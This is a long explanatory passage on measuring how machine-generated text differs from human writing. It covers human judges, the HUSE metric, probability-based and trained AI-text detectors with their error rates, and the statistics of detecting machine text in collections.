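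This result has some support beyond English journalism. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 19 annotators judge texts from 16 datasets in nine languages to find how well people can do at best. Their average accuracy was 87.6%. Explaining in the prompt how human and machine text differ partly closed the gap between them in just over half of the cases.

### What practice teaches

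The name Emily or Sarah appears in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet articles that Russell and colleagues collected. A single article that quotes someone called Sarah isn't odd, so the name is evidence only to a reader who knows how often the models use it, and only one of the study's five readers had noticed this. If 5% of human articles contained either name, and GPT-4o and a person were equally likely beforehand to be the author, finding one of the names would make GPT-4o nearly thirteen times as likely as the person to have written the article.

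Practised readers, in other words, know something about Q, the model's distribution, as well as P, the human one. Their knowledge can be specific to a model. The reader who relied most on typical machine vocabulary had never used Claude, and caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but only 80% of Claude's. (Three others who had never used Claude had no such trouble.)

A researcher can also supply this knowledge directly. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had four models write introductions to 76 linguistics articles and compared them with the originals. They used a standard scheme in which an introduction sets out the topic, points to a gap in earlier work and presents the new study. At least one of these parts is missing from 28% of the human introductions, while the models nearly always include all three.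 Human authors also occasionally open with the new study, which none of the 608 machine introductions do.

A student then read a summary of these tendencies and judged 120 introductions one at a time. Half were by Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any that Russell and colleagues tested. The student got 108 right, citing the structure of the argument in 118 cases and the writing style in only 15. There was only one reader, and nobody did the task without the summary, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the summary helped. But nobody could have discovered these tendencies from a single introduction, because an introduction that covers all three parts in order is normal.

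It is much harder to notice when a model slightly overuses a great many things. Ippolito and colleagues compared their student readers with a classifier trained on up to half a million passages, using three decoding methods for GPT-2 Large:

| | Accuracy of student readers | Accuracy of trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 64% | 88% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% |
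| Plain sampling | 71% | 79% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the readers to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Top-k sampling removes the strange word choices that readers notice, but it overuses common words, and readers don't count how often each word appears. When GPT-2 writes without a prompt, the 500 most common first tokens account for about 80% of what top-k sampling produces. In human text, it takes at least 1,100 to reach the same share.

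### Why readers can't see what is missing

A model that produces some texts too rarely must produce others too often. Readers can sometimes notice the overuse if it is concentrated in a few words or names, but it may be spread across many sentences. For example, a model could memorise a million sentences from its training data and output one at random each time. People wrote all of these sentences, so a reader who saw them one at a time would have no grounds for rejecting any, even though the model can't write a new one.

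Hashimoto and colleagues use copying from the training data as their example of what human evaluation fails to catch. A model that repeats one good sentence also passes, as long as each reader sees it only once. Showing readers many outputs together exposes the repetition immediately, but helps little against a model that copies at random from a million memorised sentences. A reader would have to read about 1,200 of its sentences, and remember them all, to have an even chance of seeing one twice.

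The best evidence against the copying model is in text that people write, because the model can't produce any new human sentence. A judge who looked up such a sentence's probability under the model would find zero and know that a person wrote it. A human reader can't look up this probability, but a program that can run the model can easily compute it.

### Two numbers are enough

HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) uses the fact that the optimal discriminator needs only two numbers for each text, P(y) and Q(y).

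The proof is short. If people and the model are equally likely sources, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a given text y is human is

$$\Pr(\text{human}\mid y)=\frac{\frac{1}{2}P(y)}{\frac{1}{2}P(y)+\frac{1}{2}Q(y)}=\frac{P(y)}{P(y)+Q(y)}$$

This is more than a half exactly when P(y) is larger than Q(y). The text's words, length and topic affect the formula only through these two probabilities. Two texts with the same pair of probabilities should therefore get the same verdict, and an evaluator who has the pair doesn't need the text. If the text responds to a prompt, both probabilities are conditional on that prompt.

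This makes the problem far smaller. A classifier that works on the pair only has to find a boundary on a plane, and a couple of hundred points may be enough for that. With raw text, it would have to learn which of countless features matter.

The numbers don't have to be exact, either. Replacing them with their logarithms changes nothing, because the logarithm can be undone. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from noisy estimates. If the estimates leave I bits of uncertainty about the optimal discriminator's verdict, then twice the lowest error they allow is above the ideal value by at most

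$$2\,(1-2^{-I})$$

With 0.1 bits of uncertainty, that comes to about 0.13.

### From ratings to a score

For Q(y), the evaluator uses the log-probability the model assigns to the text. Hashimoto and colleagues divide it by the text's length because they found this separated human and machine sentences better.

P(y) is estimated from the average rating of 20 crowdworkers, who judge how typical a sentence is on a six-option scale from "invalid" to "very typical". For Reddit sentences, the average rating correlated strongly (0.92) with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency in a large collection of Reddit comments. But this check is only possible for sentences that people write repeatedly, such as short replies. A headline that appeared once has no frequency to compare with its rating, so the metric relies on unchecked ratings there.

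The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Take 100 human texts and 100 model texts written for the same prompts.
2. Give each text two coordinates, its average rating and its length-adjusted log-probability, and rescale both so that they vary by the same amount.
3. For each text in turn, find the 16 nearest among the other 199, and guess that the text has the same origin as most of them.
4. Double the share of wrong guesses. The result is HUSE.

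A score of 1 means that the guesses were no better than chance, and 0 means that they were all correct.

Running the same procedure with the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, which is meant to measure quality. The diversity score is whatever the model's probabilities add to that:

$$\text{HUSE-D}=1+\text{HUSE}-\text{HUSE-Q}$$

The amounts by which HUSE-Q and HUSE-D fall below 1 add up to the amount by which HUSE falls below 1. The reasoning is that people can see poor quality, so any difference that shows up in the probabilities but not in the ratings must be a lack of diversity.

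That reasoning can fail, as it does in the four-sentence world when the model always writes A. With perfect ratings, A is rated the most typical. Unlike an ordinary reader, the nearest-neighbour classifier has labelled examples, so it learns that top-rated sentences mostly come from the machine. Ratings alone then reduce the doubled error to 0.4, and adding the model's probabilities doesn't lower it further. HUSE is correctly 0.4, but HUSE-Q is also 0.4 and HUSE-D is a perfect 1, even though the model writes only one sentence. If people wrote all four sentences equally often, the ratings wouldn't help the classifier and the split would work as intended, with HUSE-Q at 1 and HUSE-D at 0.25. HUSE is therefore more trustworthy than HUSE-Q or HUSE-D.

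### What happens when the temperature goes down

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the metric on four tasks with models from before 2019. The summarisation model wrote a headline for a news story, the dialogue model replied to a Reddit comment, and the story model added a last sentence to a short story. The language model wrote single news sentences with no prompt. For the story task, they also tested a retrieval system, which returns the most relevant ending from the training data.

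| | HUSE | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Summarisation, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story ending, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story ending, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Language modelling, temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

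(The paper prints 1.02 for the last HUSE-D, but its own formula gives 0.98.)

Lowering the temperature for summarisation made individual headlines look better but moved the model as a whole further from the way people write headlines. HUSE-Q rose from 0.58 to 0.92, which means that a classifier that saw only the ratings was wrong 46% of the time at the lower temperature, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But HUSE, which adds the model's probabilities, fell from 0.53 to 0.26, as the classifier's error rate dropped from about 27% to 13%.

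One news story in the test reported that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had sacked their president and general manager. The human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office", and the model at temperature 0.7 wrote a plainer one about the sacking. Crowdworkers gave both an average of 4.3, so the ratings did not distinguish them. But the model gave the human headline an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to refer to those two jobs, which revealed the model's narrow range of wording.

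In dialogue, HUSE-Q also rose sharply, from 0.56 to 0.92, while HUSE fell from 0.56 to 0.49. That fall of 0.07 may be due to chance, because with 200 texts each score has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The fall of 0.27 in summarisation, by contrast, is more than three times the standard error of the difference. For dialogue, it is safer to conclude that a large gain in the ratings brought no gain in overall closeness to human text.

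The retrieval system is a real example of a model that copies. Its endings were rated much higher than the neural model's, with a HUSE-Q of 0.47 against 0.15, though they often didn't suit the story well enough to pass as human. Its HUSE was zero because it can produce only one ending for each story, which makes almost any human-written ending impossible under the model.

All the models that sampled at temperature 1.0 had a HUSE-D of at least 0.91. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude from this that human ratings are good enough for systems that use plain sampling. That may hold for the models they tested, which were trained only to imitate text, but the four-sentence example is a reason not to rely too heavily on HUSE-D even for those models.

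### Low scores prove more than high ones

The classifier behind HUSE, like any other, can't beat the optimal discriminator. Apart from sampling error, HUSE is therefore an upper limit on how similar the two distributions are, and a low score proves that they differ. Careless ratings don't weaken this conclusion, since they can only make the sources harder to separate. Hashimoto and colleagues judged up to 20% of their ratings to be low quality, but their low scores are still evidence of a difference.

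A high score may mean that the model's text is close to human text, or that the ratings are too crude to show the difference. If the crowdworkers had clicked at random, the classifier would have had only the log-probabilities as useful input, and it might have missed a lot of nonsense with ordinary probabilities.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe the language-modelling sentences, which scored 0.86, as nearly indistinguishable from human ones. But the model dates from 2016, and the crowdworkers had to rate how typical a news sentence was without context. The classifier that Ippolito and colleagues trained on raw text was right 79% of the time on plain samples from GPT-2 Large, a later model. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifier saw passages much longer than a sentence, which are easier to classify. Still, its accuracy makes weak ratings at least as plausible an explanation for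 the 0.86 as a nearly perfect model.

### The price of the metric

Evaluating each system takes 20 ratings for each of 200 texts, or 4,000 in all. Hashimoto and colleagues paid a dollar for every 25 ratings, so the total cost was $160. The ratings of the human texts can be reused for other systems on the same task, but every new model or temperature needs 2,000 more. Scores were often similar with only 50 texts, but reducing the number of raters was riskier. Ten per sentence were enough for the story endings, which were easy to identify, while summarisation needed at least 20.

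Length is a more serious problem, because every text in these experiments was a sentence or a short reply. We can reasonably ask how typical "you were focusing on other things" is as an answer to a comment, but the question has no clear meaning for an 800-word article, because articles that long don't recur word for word.

The evaluator must also be able to get the probability the model assigns to human text. A chat service that returns only text doesn't provide this, and neither do most diffusion language models.

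Decoding methods that cut off improbable tokens cause a different problem. If nucleus sampling excluded each human-written token independently with 8% probability, 57% of ten-token human headlines would contain at least one excluded token. Those headlines would have probability zero under the model, and they could not be plotted on the plane because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

An evaluator could treat every such headline as certainly human. HUSE could then never exceed 0.43 for this decoding method, however good its headlines were, and would mostly measure the cutoff. Or the evaluator could use the model's probabilities from before the cutoff, which are nonzero but come from a different distribution than the one that produced the text. Hashimoto and colleagues avoided this choice by varying only the temperature, which never reduces a probability to zero. They left out beam search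 because they expected it to score close to zero.

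## What do detectors that judge one text at a time show?

The best detectors now catch almost all text that current models write from an ordinary prompt, and they very rarely flag anything written before ChatGPT. These results prove that the model distribution Q differs from the human distribution P. They don't show that the difference matters to a reader, because a punctuation habit can be enough to identify a model's text. When a detector fails, we learn very little about the model, since a better detector might succeed on the same texts.

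### Scores from token probabilities

Some detectors need no examples of machine text. They run a passage through a language model, look up the probability the model gave to each token, and combine these into one score. The simplest is the average log-likelihood:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is everything before it, and L is the number of tokens. The detector treats a high score as evidence that a machine wrote the text. For a single text, the score is the negative logarithm of generative perplexity, so the low perplexity that developers of diffusion models report as an achievement is treated here as a sign of machine authorship.

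A variant uses each token's rank, which is 1 if the model gave that token the highest probability, 2 if it gave it the second highest, and so on. The variant averages the logarithms of the ranks, so the step from 1st to 10th counts as much as the step from 100th to 1,000th.

These scores work because people choose improbable tokens more often than models do. Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, had Llama 2 13B continue news articles, stories and Reddit answers, and scored the results with a different model. Human writers went outside the group of most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability more often than Llama did, though the gap was small for news.

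The weakness of a plain average is that some passages are hard to predict whoever writes them. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, dealt with this by comparing each text with slightly altered copies of itself. A second model blanked out pairs of words until 15% of the text was gone, then filled the gaps. It did this 100 times, and the score is the average drop in log-probability:

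$$d(y)=\log p(y)-\text{average of }\log p(\tilde{y})\text{ over the altered copies }\tilde{y}$$

DetectGPT is based on the hypothesis that a model's text sits near a local peak of the model's own probability function, so most small changes make the text less probable. Mitchell and colleagues call this property curvature, since a peak curves downward on all sides. Small changes to human text may make it either more or less probable. On news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.97 across five models, compared with 0.83 for average log-likelihood and 0.87 for log-rank.

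Scoring a hundred copies of every text is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compared each token with the other tokens that could have stood in its place, whose probabilities come from the same run of the model. When a single model does all the scoring, the formula is

$$d(y)=\frac{\sum_t\left(\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\mu_t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

where μ_t is the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model at position t, and σ_t is the standard deviation.

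In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37 as the next word after "President", "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. If 28 other words share the rest equally, at 0.01 each, then μ is −2.24 and σ is 1.52.

| Next word | Log-probability | Rank | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | −0.99 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Donald | −2.21 | 3 | 0.0 |
| One of the 28 others | −4.61 | 4 or lower | −1.6 |

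A single word can't show whether a machine wrote a text, but small tendencies add up over many words. If the tokens of a 100-token text were on average 0.3 standard deviations above their μ, and all positions had the same σ, the text would score 100 × 0.3 / √100 = 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scores about 3 and human text about 0. Their method was more accurate than DetectGPT and took four minutes on a test that took DetectGPT 22 hours.

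Bao and colleagues explain the gap by saying that models learn how people write collectively and so lean towards probable words, which individual writers don't. This can't be the whole explanation. When a program samples from the scoring model without altering its probabilities, each token's log-probability is μ_t on average, by definition, so the numerator averages zero. A typical score of 3 suggests that the decoding method favoured probable tokens. To that extent, the detector measures the sampling method as well as what the model learned.

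### Classifiers trained on labelled texts

Other detectors learn from examples. A developer collects human and machine texts, and trains a neural network to turn each text y into a number s(y) between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for machine text and z = 0 for human text, training minimises the average of

$$-z\log s(y)-(1-z)\log(1-s(y))$$

which is largest when the network is confident and wrong. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible average belongs to s(y) = Q(y)/(P(y) + Q(y)), which is the optimal discriminator's probability that a machine wrote the text. But P and Q in this formula are the human and machine texts that the developer happened to collect. A detector can be close to perfect on those and poor on anything else.

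Researchers often build detectors from BERT or RoBERTa, small older language models that take little compute to retrain. Companies that sell detectors put more work into choosing training examples. According to the *Pangram Text Technical Report* (2024), Pangram first trains its classifier as usual, then adds only increasingly difficult examples to the training set, a method called hard negative mining.

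A general-purpose language model can also judge whether a text is machine-generated when prompted to do so. Desai and colleagues put the cost at $27 per 1,000 documents with Sol, an OpenAI model, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1.

### Near-zero error rates

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including reviews, blogs, news, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write a counterpart to each. These are the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as machine-written, with ranges covering the four models.

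| | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa misses so little because it flags nearly everything.

Jabarian and Imas report even lower error rates for Pangram when they choose the best threshold for each genre using the test texts themselves. These thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. People who use a detector don't know the origin of the texts they are checking, so they can't choose a threshold this way. The error rates at the fixed threshold are therefore a better guide to how Pangram would perform in practice.

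Half of the human passages came from novels written before 2000, and some of these excerpts had no full stops. The human excerpts averaged school grade 45 on a readability formula, while the machine versions scored at grades 8 to 10, so this half of the test may have been easy. But Pangram did about as well on news and blogs.

In later tests, Pangram also rarely flagged older human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports one false flag in 5,000 abstracts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4%.

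Pangram's website reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender points out that a perfect result usually means something is wrong with the test, for example that the test essays were also in the training data. That is a fair worry about any public collection of old text. The best reply to it comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. Few people publish their admissions essays, so the detectors are unlikely to have trained on them.

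Epoch AI also found that the three detectors missed at most 1% of the text that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short, plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. The detectors did worst on scientific prose, where each missed about a quarter of the imitations.

### What counts as an error when a person used AI to edit?

All of these tests use texts that are either entirely human or entirely machine-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, looked at the cases in between. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash then polished each abstract, and also wrote a new one from the full article. (A further version, polished with the article at hand,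 gave results in between.) Here are the shares that the two detectors flagged at a threshold of 0.5:

| | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Originals, 2023–25 | 15% | 9% |
| Polished by Gemini, 2013–15 | 64% | 38% |
| Polished by Gemini, 2023–25 | 80% | 49% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97% | 84–85% |

Karr and colleagues call the polished abstracts lightly edited and use them to represent the help that many institutions allow. If that is right, the detectors would wrongly flag the work of a large share of honest authors. But Gemini was prompted to improve the prose, not only to correct its grammar, so the figures may be much too high for authors who only had a model fix mistakes.

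In *Large Language Model Turnover*, Pangram labelled 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field, and flagged the other 55% to 74%, similar to the share in the table. There, the unflagged abstracts count as the detector's mistakes, while Karr and colleagues worry about the flagged ones. Which view is right depends on what the rules allow, and the detector's score can't show that. The score depends on the wording and can't show whose ideas the text contains.

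The recent originals are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts but 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues found that texts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to get higher scores, and suggest that detectors may treat some disciplines unfairly. However, neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15. If theologians' ordinary style were the cause, the detectors should have flagged some of those too. It seems more likely that theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or that their style has changed.

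### Fifty false accusations

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution should decide what false positive rate it can accept and set the detector's threshold to match. Their strict limit is 0.5%. If 10,000 students each hand in an essay they wrote themselves, a detector at that limit will flag about 50 of the essays.

How far to trust a flag depends on how many of the essays are machine-written. Suppose the detector also catches 95% of those.

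| Machine-written essays out of 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 25 | 0.5% |

The detector is the same in every row. In the second row, it labels 99.5% of the essays correctly, yet a third of the students it flags are innocent. A program that labelled every essay as human would be 99% accurate on the same essays without catching anyone. Bender argues against quoting a single accuracy figure because it depends on the mix of texts in the test, and because anyone can bring one of the two error rates to zero by ignoring the other.

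A lower false positive rate helps. The Decoder (2026) reports Pangram's claim that version 4 makes one mistake in 24,000 documents. If that is the false positive rate, a batch of 10,000 human essays would produce any false flags less than half the time. At the independent figure of one in 5,000, the same batch would produce two false flags, though the uncertainty around that figure allows up to eleven.

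A second flag also adds less evidence than one might expect, because if an author's natural style resembles a model's, a detector is likely to flag that author's next essay too. Agreement between detectors is not independent evidence either if they react to the same features. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that a prospective client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged a sample McGraw had written without AI.

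### When the conditions change

How well detectors that use token probabilities work depends on the decoding method. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, generated text from Llama 3.2 3B with 37 decoding settings. They tested the detectors under favourable conditions, including scoring the text with the same model that generated it. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.97 when nucleus sampling kept only the top half of the probability mass, but 0.78 at a setting close to plain sampling. The formula predicts this drop, since plain sampling doesn't favour probable tokens.

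At a temperature of 1.3, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.17, and the AUROC of Binoculars, a related detector, fell to 0.002. The generated text was mostly nonsense, and its tokens were so improbable that both detectors ranked it as more human than the human-written text.

Trained classifiers worked in all 37 settings if their training data included those settings, but they worked less well on new human text. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts, which included BBC articles, with news from other outlets, the accuracy of their RoBERTa classifier fell to 72%. If the classifier still caught about 95% of the machine text, and the test had equal numbers of human and machine texts, it must have labeled roughly half of the new human articles as machine-generated.

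A threshold that suits one kind of writing can fail on another. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), average log-likelihood and log-rank wrongly flagged over 99% of academic texts by non-native English writers. An error rate that high mostly shows that the threshold was wrong for academic prose. Texts that a model saw in training cause a similar problem, since they look unusually predictable. NPR reports that one detector labeled part of a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

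Short texts are also harder to judge. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* that token scores vary most at the beginning of a text, where the model has little context, so most of a short text's scores are unreliable.

The evidence on rewritten machine text is mixed. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram detected nearly all longer passages after a program had reworded them. Karr and colleagues used a different program and a later version of Pangram, and found that both detectors missed more than 96% of the reworded texts. NPR describes a third study, in which people did the rewriting and Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers.

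### What a detector's accuracy says about the model

Total variation distance takes the largest gap over all sets of texts, including the set that a detector flags, so

$$TV(P,Q)\;\ge\;\text{share of machine text flagged}-\text{share of human text flagged}$$

The right-hand side is known as Youden's J, and Jabarian and Imas maximised it to find their best thresholds. For GPT-4.1 and Pangram at the fixed threshold, it is 98.7% minus 0%. Apart from sampling error, the total variation distance between the human passages and GPT-4.1's versions must therefore be at least 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. (The inequality also puts a ceiling on what any detector can achieve.)

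This is strong evidence about those passages and that prompt, but it doesn't show what the difference is. Imagine a model whose texts all contain an em dash but are otherwise exactly like the human texts that contain one. If 30% of human texts contain an em dash, a detector that looks only for the dash catches all of the model's texts and flags 30% of the human ones, so the distance is 0.7. Few readers would object to this model, though its distance is far above the 0.2 of the earlier model that writes gibberish one time in five.

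Real detectors pick up on such habits. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch told NPR that frequent em dashes, the word "delve" and ideas grouped in threes can contribute to a text being flagged, although detectors weigh patterns across the whole text. Epoch AI removed titles and headings from every passage before testing so that detectors could not rely on that formatting.

A detector that does no better than chance gives a lower limit of zero, which adds no information. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a detector that missed most of a model's texts even though the model's distribution was far from the human one. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts as fully human. In May 2026 Pangram released an update, presumably trained on text from the new model, that caught far more of the abstracts.

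The AUROC of 0.002 for high-temperature text is a more extreme case. The detector ranks nearly every pair of texts the wrong way round, which means it separates the two sources almost perfectly, and reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.998. Treating a low AUROC as a sign of human-like writing would wrongly rank this nonsensical text as the most human-like.

### Training a discriminator as a metric

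Researchers can train their own classifier for the model they want to evaluate and use its accuracy as a measure of the distance between human and machine text. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues did this in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) for nine open models that wrote one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained BERT on equal numbers of human and machine replies and tested it on held-out replies. In the standard setup its accuracy was at least 85%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.7. With the best adjustments to the models and prompts, accuracy was still 70% to 80%.

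Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that are easy to name, to find out which ones distinguished the models' replies from people's. Word count, average word length, the number of emojis or hashtags, and toxicity were all useful, depending on the platform. They also compared the topics and emotions in the replies. Some of the models that were hardest to detect with BERT, including Llama 3.1 8B, were among those that differed from people on the most topics and emotions. So within this study, a lower detection rate did not always mean that a model was closer to human writing in other respects.

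This kind of metric takes a lot of work to use, because every new model, decoding setting or type of text needs its own classifier and a new set of training texts. An old classifier can be much less accurate on new kinds of text. When Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa on low-temperature text, it was right 95% of the time on similar text but only 63% of the time on text from temperatures above 1.

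The results are also hard to compare between papers. A larger classifier, or one with more training data, will usually find more differences, so a model that scored 70% in one study and 80% in another may not have changed. With commercial detectors, researchers don't have to train a classifier, but the detectors can change without notice, as the GPT-5.4 case shows.

Comparisons are safer when one team uses the same method for every pair of sources. *Hitting a Moving Target* did this with pairs of language models, measuring how often a classifier confused their outputs. The more often the classifier confused two models, the better a detector trained on one model's outputs worked on the other's.

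## What can a collection of texts reveal that a single text cannot?

A collection of texts from one source shows how often the source repeats itself and what it never writes. A single text shows neither, so no method that scores texts one at a time can penalise mode collapse. Collections also make small differences between human and machine text easier to detect, and they let researchers estimate how much of a body of writing is machine-generated without identifying which texts are.

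### Why averaging single-text scores can't work

An evaluator who uses human ratings, a detector or a language model prompted to act as a judge usually gives each text a number and then averages the numbers. Any score of this kind is a sample-level score. If s(y) is the score of text y, a model with distribution Q gets an average of

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,s(y)\;\le\;\max_y s(y)$$

If a model is judged by the average score of its individual texts, it can get the highest possible average by always writing the top-scoring text. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* proves a special case of this: a model that collapses to a single text can achieve the best possible generative perplexity. There, the score is log R(y), the log-probability that a reference model R assigns to text y. The same argument holds for any way of scoring texts one at a time, even if the scores come from human judges who make no mistakes.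 When a model responds to prompts, it can get the highest average by giving one fixed answer to each prompt, and its output can still look varied to someone who never repeats a prompt.

A score can give human writing the best average only if it gives the same top score to every text that people write. In the four-sentence world, A, B, C and D would all have to score the same, and a model that always writes A would then tie with people. With any other scores, some model that repeats a single text has a higher average than people do.

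Closeness to human writing also behaves differently from an average. A model that always writes A has a total variation distance of 0.6 from people, and a model that writes only B, C and D, equally often, has a distance of 0.4. Now build a generator that uses the A-only model 40% of the time and the other model 60% of the time. It writes all four sentences exactly as often as people do, so its distance is 0. Its average on a sample-level score always lies between the averages of the two models it combines, so the score can't register that two bad models have made a perfect one. (Test perplexity escapes this argument because it averages over human texts, not the model's.)

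### Five As in a row

In the four-sentence world, people write A with probability 0.4, so a reader can learn very little from one A. People would produce five As in a row with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, while the collapsed model produces them every time. If both sources were equally likely beforehand, the odds after five As are 98 to 1 in favour of the model. A reader who has never heard of this model would still find the run suspicious, because recognising it as unusual only requires knowing how people write.

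Omissions take more texts to detect. Suppose a model never writes D, which makes up 20% of human texts, but keeps A, B and C in their human proportions. Each text it writes is ordinary, and so are most groups of five. But only about 1% of groups of twenty human texts would lack D (0.8²⁰), so its absence from a group that size is informative.

### A limit for one text, and a way past it

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the link between total variation and a detector's error rates into a limit on the AUROC. At a false positive rate of x, the detector catches at most x + TV of the machine text, and never more than all of it. The area under that line is

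$$\text{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}+TV-\frac{TV^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595, which is barely better than guessing. This limit falls towards 0.5 as models come closer to human writing. Even the best detector may fall short of the limit, as in the four-sentence world, where the limit is 0.92 but the best detector gets only 0.8.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that this limit applies to one observation, and that investigators often have more. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If all n texts come independently from the same source, the distance that matters is the one between whole sets of n texts, and it approaches 1 exponentially:

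$$TV_n = 1-e^{-nI+o(n)}$$

Here I is the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever P and Q differ, and o(n) is a correction that becomes negligible relative to n as n grows. For the model that always writes A, I is −log 0.4 and the correction is zero, so the formula gives 1 − 0.4ⁿ. The distance rises from 0.6 for one text to 0.99 for five.

Chakraborty and colleagues also find that the number of texts needed grows as 1/TV². For example, suppose people use a certain turn of phrase in 50% of their texts and a model uses it in 60%, with no other difference. The TV is 0.1, and a judge who knows both rates needs about 265 texts from one source to be right 95% of the time. If the model's rate is 55%, the TV is half as large and the judge needs about 1,080 texts, four times as many.

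Some differences take fewer texts to detect. If a model never writes a kind of text that makes up 10% of human writing, but otherwise matches human writing, the TV is again 0.1, yet 22 texts are enough for the same accuracy. One text of the missing kind proves that a person wrote the collection, and a long run without one suggests the model wrote it. The 1/TV² rule therefore describes the hard cases, where both sources produce the same kinds of text at slightly different rates.

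In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUROC of 0.73 when given one text and 0.97 when given two from the same source. That improvement seems too large. If the classifier's scores followed a bell curve and the two texts gave equal, independent evidence, the second text should have raised the AUROC to only about 0.81. Something else probably contributed, and having some of the same texts in both training and test pairs would be enough to explain the difference.

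### What the reply assumes

The reply depends on the texts being independent, but texts by one person are not independent draws from P, which describes people as a whole. Suppose 40% of people always write A, and everyone else has one other sentence that they always write. P is unchanged, but a randomly chosen person now produces five As with probability 40%, compared with 1% for five independent draws, and five texts from that person give no more evidence than one. Real authors vary their sentences more than this, but they do have favourite words and subjects. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts by adding terms to the number of texts required. These terms grow with the strength of the dependence and the number of texts on each topic.

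Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that extra text can't make the best possible classifier worse, but that its error is guaranteed to fall to zero only with further assumptions about how the two sources differ. Schnell also doubts that there is a single distribution of human prose, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an exam write differently.

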